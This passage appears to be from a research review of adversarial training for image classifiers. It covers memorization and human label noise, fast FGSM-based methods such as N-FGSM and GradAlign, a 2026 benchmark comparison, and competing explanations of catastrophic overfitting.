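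Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, tested the effect of rare images by removing them from the training set of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They counted an image as rare if its self-influence was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. Without these images, an adversarially trained ResNet18 classified 92% of typical test images correctly, and 52% under attack. With all of them included, it classified 85% correctly, and 44% under attack. Some rare images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, and learning them makes the model worse at distinguishing the two classes. Ordinary training did not show this harm.

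Adversarial training did fit the rare images when it ran long enough. Accuracy on similar test images rose to about 40%, but accuracy under attack stayed around 10%. Evidently, memorizing a rare image robustly does little to make the model robust on similar ones.

### Clean labels are not enough

Sanyal, Dokania and their co-authors acknowledge that clean labels alone do not make a network robust, and they suspect that poor representations are part of the problem. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, infers that memorization is not the source of adversarial vulnerability, because earlier work traces that vulnerability to features that predict the class but are easy to disturb. The survey offers no experiment of its own on this point. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could be fragile because of such features and become more fragile through memorization.

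The ICLR paper tests the idea about representations by training a network on more detailed labels. CIFAR-100's 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 directly on the broad groups and another on the 100 fine classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group so that both predicted the broad groups. The network trained on fine labels had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tried. The paper also reports a gain on Restricted ImageNet, using 60 fine classes in 10 groups, such as six breeds within "dog".

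On artificial data like that of Theorem 3, where each class consists of many separate discs, giving every disc its own label also widened the margin around the data. Adversarial training widened it further, so fine labels help an ordinarily trained network but do not replace adversarial training.

### Human labeling mistakes

In the ICLR paper's experiments, all the added label noise was random, unlike the mistakes of human labelers. The difference matters because about 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, according to estimates cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026).

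Paleka and Sanyal compared human labeling mistakes with uniform noise, and their result is the most important qualification to the 2021 findings. They used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 for which three online workers labeled each training image. The majority vote is wrong for about 9% of the images. They trained ResNet34 networks to completely fit the majority-vote labels, the original labels, or labels with uniform noise at the same 9% rate. Under PGD attack, the network that had memorized the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, while the one trained with uniform noise was clearly less robust. Uniform noise also hurt robustness more than human mistakes did on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong.

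The majority vote is the least noisy version of CIFAR-10N. According to *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024), taking one worker's label for each image gives 17% noise, and taking the worst of the three gives 40%. The finding that wrong labels did almost no harm on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to labels that have already had some checking.

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to the long tail of image collections, the many rare kinds of image that each make up a tiny share of the data. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 common groups and the other half to 100,000 rare ones. If 1,000 wrong labels all fall in rare groups, they can endanger at most 1,000 of those groups, which hold 0.5% of inputs. If the wrong labels are instead spread evenly over the data, about 500 fall in the common groups, around 50 in each, and an attacker with a moderate budget can reach a mislabelled example from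 almost any input in those groups. They prove similarly that with uniform noise, every classifier that fits the labels has a substantial adversarial error, whereas with noise confined to the tail, some classifier fits the labels and remains almost fully robust.

That classifier is wrong only at the mislabeled points, and the theorem does not show that a neural network would learn it. The experimental support comes from memorization scores, which are higher on average for the CIFAR-10 images that people mislabeled than for other images. This suggests that the mislabeled images are unusual.

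Some human mistakes don't fit this account. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) trained 1,500 networks on the CIFAR-10N labels from single workers, leaving out different examples each time. For a noticeable group of mislabeled images, the networks usually gave the wrong label even when they hadn't trained on that image. Many of these images formed tight clusters, such as a set of deer that workers had called horses. The networks had learned a consistent mistake from the cluster and didn't need to memorize each image.

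Such clusters might also do little harm to robustness, since they move the boundary between deer and horses without scattering isolated wrong labels among correct ones. Lim and colleagues cite a drop in natural accuracy of up to 6% compared with artificial noise that confuses the same classes equally often, but they did not measure adversarial error. Repeating the robustness test with that artificial noise would help show whether human mistakes do less harm because they fall on rare images or because they mix up classes that already look alike.

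## Experiments on cheap adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation. Training with FGSM takes less, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. *Make Some Noise* proposes a remedy that adds almost no computation and builds on two earlier remedies, a random start and a penalty called GradAlign.

### A random start and GradAlign

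Wong and colleagues took their remedy from "free" adversarial training, a method that starts each attack from the change it computed for the previous batch of images. Networks trained this way withstood PGD, and Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came simply from starting the attack somewhere other than the original image. Their method, RS-FGSM, draws random noise η between −ε and ε for each pixel, takes one step from the noisy image, and clips the total change δ to the budget:

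δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)) )

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the random start raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44.01%, and a longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12. With a step of 16/255, robust accuracy collapsed again. Stopping plain FGSM training early gave only 38.86% robust accuracy and cut natural accuracy from 85% to 71%.

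RS-FGSM also collapses when training uses a larger perturbation budget. In an experiment by de Jorge and colleagues, a network trained with RS-FGSM at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 46.08%. Training at 12/255 reduced this to zero, even though the test attacks were still limited to 8/255.

GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, works on the loss instead of the starting point. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, and adds a penalty proportional to

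1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y), ∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y) )

The cosine is 1 when both gradients point the same way, as they always do for a linear classifier. GradAlign pushes a neural network toward this condition near each training image, so that a single step still approximates the worst case well. It prevented collapse at budgets too large for RS-FGSM and narrowed the gap to PGD-10 training. However, training must differentiate the gradient itself, so GradAlign needs three times as much computation as FGSM by de Jorge and colleagues' count.

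### How N-FGSM works

N-FGSM (the N is for noise) changes RS-FGSM in two ways. It uses more noise than the budget would allow an attacker, and it does not clip the result. Each training image goes through three steps:

1. Draw η for every pixel uniformly between −k and k, where k is 2ε by default.
2. Add the noise to the image: x_aug = x + η.
3. Take one FGSM step of size α from there, where α is ε by default: x′ = x_aug + α · sign(∇ L(f(x_aug), y)).

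The network then trains on x′ with the original label. With a budget of 8, a pixel can move by up to 16 + 8 = 24 from its original value.

De Jorge and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as data augmentation, like the random crops and flips commonly used to train image classifiers. Researchers don't clip a cropped image back toward the original before attacking it, so the team sees no reason to clip a noisy one.

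Without clipping, the perturbation keeps the whole gradient step, whereas clipping it to the budget can remove some or all of the step. For example, if a pixel has a budget of 8, noise of +12 and a gradient step of +8, the total is +20, which clipping cuts to +8. Clipping the noise alone would also give +8, so the gradient step adds nothing. If the step is −8, the total is +4, which is only 4 below the clipped noise, so half the step is lost. Averaged over all possible noise values, clipping removes a quarter of an 8-unit step when the noise ranges up to 8, and half of it when the noise ranges up to 16. This makes the training examples more like random noise, which does little to make a network robust.

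Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients, then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise.

### What the ablations show

Larger training perturbations alone do not prevent the collapse. Without noise, de Jorge and colleagues got zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with long steps. With noise up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, robust accuracy was 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε reduced it to zero. A longer step therefore needs more noise. Noise also reduces natural accuracy less than a longer gradient step does.

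With the default settings, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with a third of the computation. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 6/255, N-FGSM had 17.12% accuracy under the PGD-50-10 attack, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%. RS-FGSM, an older remedy, did not collapse and scored about 16.5%, so N-FGSM's advantage over it was small. At 2/255, where none of the methods collapsed, plain FGSM scored slightly higher than N-FGSM (38.21% to 38.07%).

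PGD-10 training still gives higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM, and its lead grows with the perturbation budget. De Jorge and colleagues report that a PGD-10 attack takes ten times as much computation as an N-FGSM attack. The ratio is smaller when the weight update is included, because PGD-10 then needs eleven passes per batch and N-FGSM needs two. Two-step PGD is not a safe compromise, because it collapsed at larger perturbation budgets where N-FGSM did not.

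### How reliable is N-FGSM?

N-FGSM's default settings did not work everywhere, although de Jorge and colleagues call the method "reliable" in the paper's subtitle. On SVHN at 12/255, they had to raise the noise to 3ε. With a larger network, they needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a shorter step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. GradAlign was harder to tune because it needed a different setting for every budget, and they found no competitive setting for the larger network on SVHN at budgets of 6/255 and above. N-FGSM is thus more reliable than the competing methods of 2022, but its defaults may not work on a new dataset. It also doesn't prevent robust overfitting, which appeared when they trained for longer.

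N-FGSM did much worse in a later test on medical images. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, ran it on PathMNIST at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 1.90% under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, which adjusts the step size during training, scored 35.54%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM scored 15.52% and SORA 18.56%. The team searched for better settings for the older methods, but either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found that such settings did badly on datasets like CIFAR-10. They were promoting a rival method, but a slightly unfavorable set-up would be hard to accept as the explanation for a score near zero.

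### The 2026 benchmark

Papers on fast adversarial training usually use different networks, training lengths and other settings, so their scores are hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times on the same networks for 100 rounds at a budget of 8/255. Nearly all the methods also used weight averaging, where the network is tested with a running average of its weights instead of the latest ones. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time in seconds.

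| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
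| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |

The first time column is for CIFAR-10 and the second for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

These results confirm the main claim of the 2022 paper. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and GradAlign differ in accuracy by less than the spread between runs, and GradAlign takes 2.9 times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM is more accurate and more than four times as fast.

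Newer methods have overtaken N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from earlier gradients, and LIET, which removes label information from the attack's starting point, beat it on all three datasets but take 14% to 40% longer. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the harder datasets. FGSM-RS-CS is more accurate and slightly faster than N-FGSM on both CIFAR datasets, reaching 48.64% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM remains one of the best choices when compute is limited. Pan also co-authored LIET, though the benchmark's code is public.

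In their benchmark, Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images, so a network that collapses late in training is scored on its earlier state. This is probably why plain FGSM gets 37.28% rather than zero. They conclude that single-step methods can surpass PGD training, but PGD scores only 44.33% without weight averaging, which the single-step methods used. With averaging, PGD is ahead on both CIFAR sets and 0.11 points behind LIET on Tiny-ImageNet.

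### A distorted loss surface

Wong and colleagues first blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the perturbations. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly the full budget. RS-FGSM with a step of 16/255 does the same, because clipping sets the total change to +8/255 or −8/255 whatever the initial noise within 8/255. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) recount evidence against this explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but forced every change to the full budget, and the network did not collapse. They suggested instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller. N-FGSM is evidence against this second explanation, since its perturbations are larger.

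Researchers agree more widely on how a collapsed network behaves. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) both report that such a network can withstand a full-size perturbation but fail under a smaller one. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. The network has learned to classify inputs correctly at the perturbation size used in training, but it misclassifies them at some smaller sizes. FGSM's single full-size step skips those sizes, while PGD's smaller steps reach them.

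*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped CIFAR-10 images by the length of their gradients and trained a separate network on each group. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapsed first.

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fixed step size makes the distortion worse. SORA therefore estimates how curved the loss is, sets a maximum step accordingly, and draws each pixel's step at random below that maximum. On PathMNIST, removing the curvature estimate cut accuracy against PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draw cut it only to 45.35%.

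A distorted surface explains why FGSM stops working. It does not explain why training produces the distortion in the first place.

### Features added to the images

Dokania, Sanyal and de Jorge took up that question with Ortiz-Jimenez and others in a study published in the journal TMLR in 2023. An earlier workshop version had the title *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*. Instead of changing the training method, they changed the data. They gave each class its own simple pattern v(y), with a value of +1 or −1 at every pixel, and added it to each image of that class with strength β:

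x̃ = x + β · v(y)

They then trained networks with FGSM. Training on the original CIFAR-10 does not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. With the patterns added, training collapsed when their strength, β, was close to the budget. Much weaker patterns made no difference, and much stronger ones made the network highly robust because an attacker could not erase them.

At β = 8 and ε = 6, an attacker can reduce a pattern's strength from 8 to 2. The weakened pattern still indicates the right class, though the image's own light and dark areas can easily mask it. A classifier can label unaltered images perfectly from the pattern alone, but to be robust it also needs the harder features of the original photograph.

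To find out which features the networks used, the researchers tested them on images without patterns and on images carrying another class's pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the photograph and the pattern. An FGSM-trained network did the same until about the eighth round of training, when it collapsed and began to rely on the pattern alone, as an ordinarily trained network does.

They propose that the network must become more curved to combine the two kinds of feature. PGD accounts for this curvature, and training with it keeps the curvature in check. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it eventually fails to produce effective attacks, and the network can go back to using the easy feature. After the collapse, the FGSM-trained network's curvature was about 100 times that of the PGD-trained network.

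A control experiment supports this. The researchers removed everything from each photograph that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine them. The curvature stayed low, and none of the settings they had tried before caused a collapse.

The study shows that features in the data can cause a collapse, which is stronger evidence than the earlier observations of collapsed networks. It is less certain that they cause the collapses that occur on ordinary images. The curvature rises in a similar way on those images, and removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 prevented collapse at 8/255, raising robust accuracy from 0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, however, robust accuracy stayed at zero with the same filter.

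The remedies N-FGSM and GradAlign prevented the induced collapse, but some values of β required stronger settings. On ImageNet-100 with added patterns, even PGD, the usual test, failed to find adversarial examples for collapsed networks, while AutoAttack found them.

### Patterns in the attack itself

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that FGSM's perturbations come to act as triggers. If the changes to cat images share a pattern, the network can classify them as cats from that pattern alone. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify FGSM examples at least as accurately as unaltered images. In this explanation, the easy feature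 comes from the attack, whereas in the TMLR study it was in the data.

They tested this with a penalty on patterns that the perturbations for one class have in common. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, adding the penalty to RS-FGSM raised its final robust accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 14.76%. They also found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights, and that penalizing these weights prevented the collapse too. Collapsed networks recovered after one round of training on unaltered images, but they tended to collapse again once adversarial training resumed.

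The penalty's success does not prove that triggers caused the collapse, since GradAlign and plain noise also prevent it and neither targets class patterns. Some of the paper's measurements also fit the theory poorly. Perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped almost completely after it, the opposite of what strong triggers would produce. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of each perturbation. Most of their tests allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

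### Drifting weights

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined why training does not undo the damage. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved both its current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two saves, the current network's accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under attack stayed between 44% and 46%.

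Pan then mixed the two sets of weights along a straight line from the average to the current weights. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5% along the way. On lines ending at weights from after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss barely changes as robustness falls, minimizing it does little to restore robustness. This fits the distorted-surface account well, because the loss comes from FGSM, which no longer finds the network's weak points.

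His remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. He applied it to a new single-step method that, without the reset, collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, level with PGD training with weight averaging. The new method also scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, above every method in the benchmark. No reset occurred on those two datasets, so these results are due to the training method.

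The evidence for the reset itself is weak. It was used in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, and resetting that run at a fixed time worked almost as well, which suggests that the run recovered because of the averaged weights. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

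Where training starts also matters. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted an already robust network to new images with plain FGSM. It did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Collapse became a problem at 16/255 when they trained all the weights, but the network remained stable even at 32/255 when they trained only the last layer. They suggest that restricting the weights keeps the network close to its robust starting point. At 8/255 on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68% accuracy against PGD-10, but GradAlign took 51% longer.
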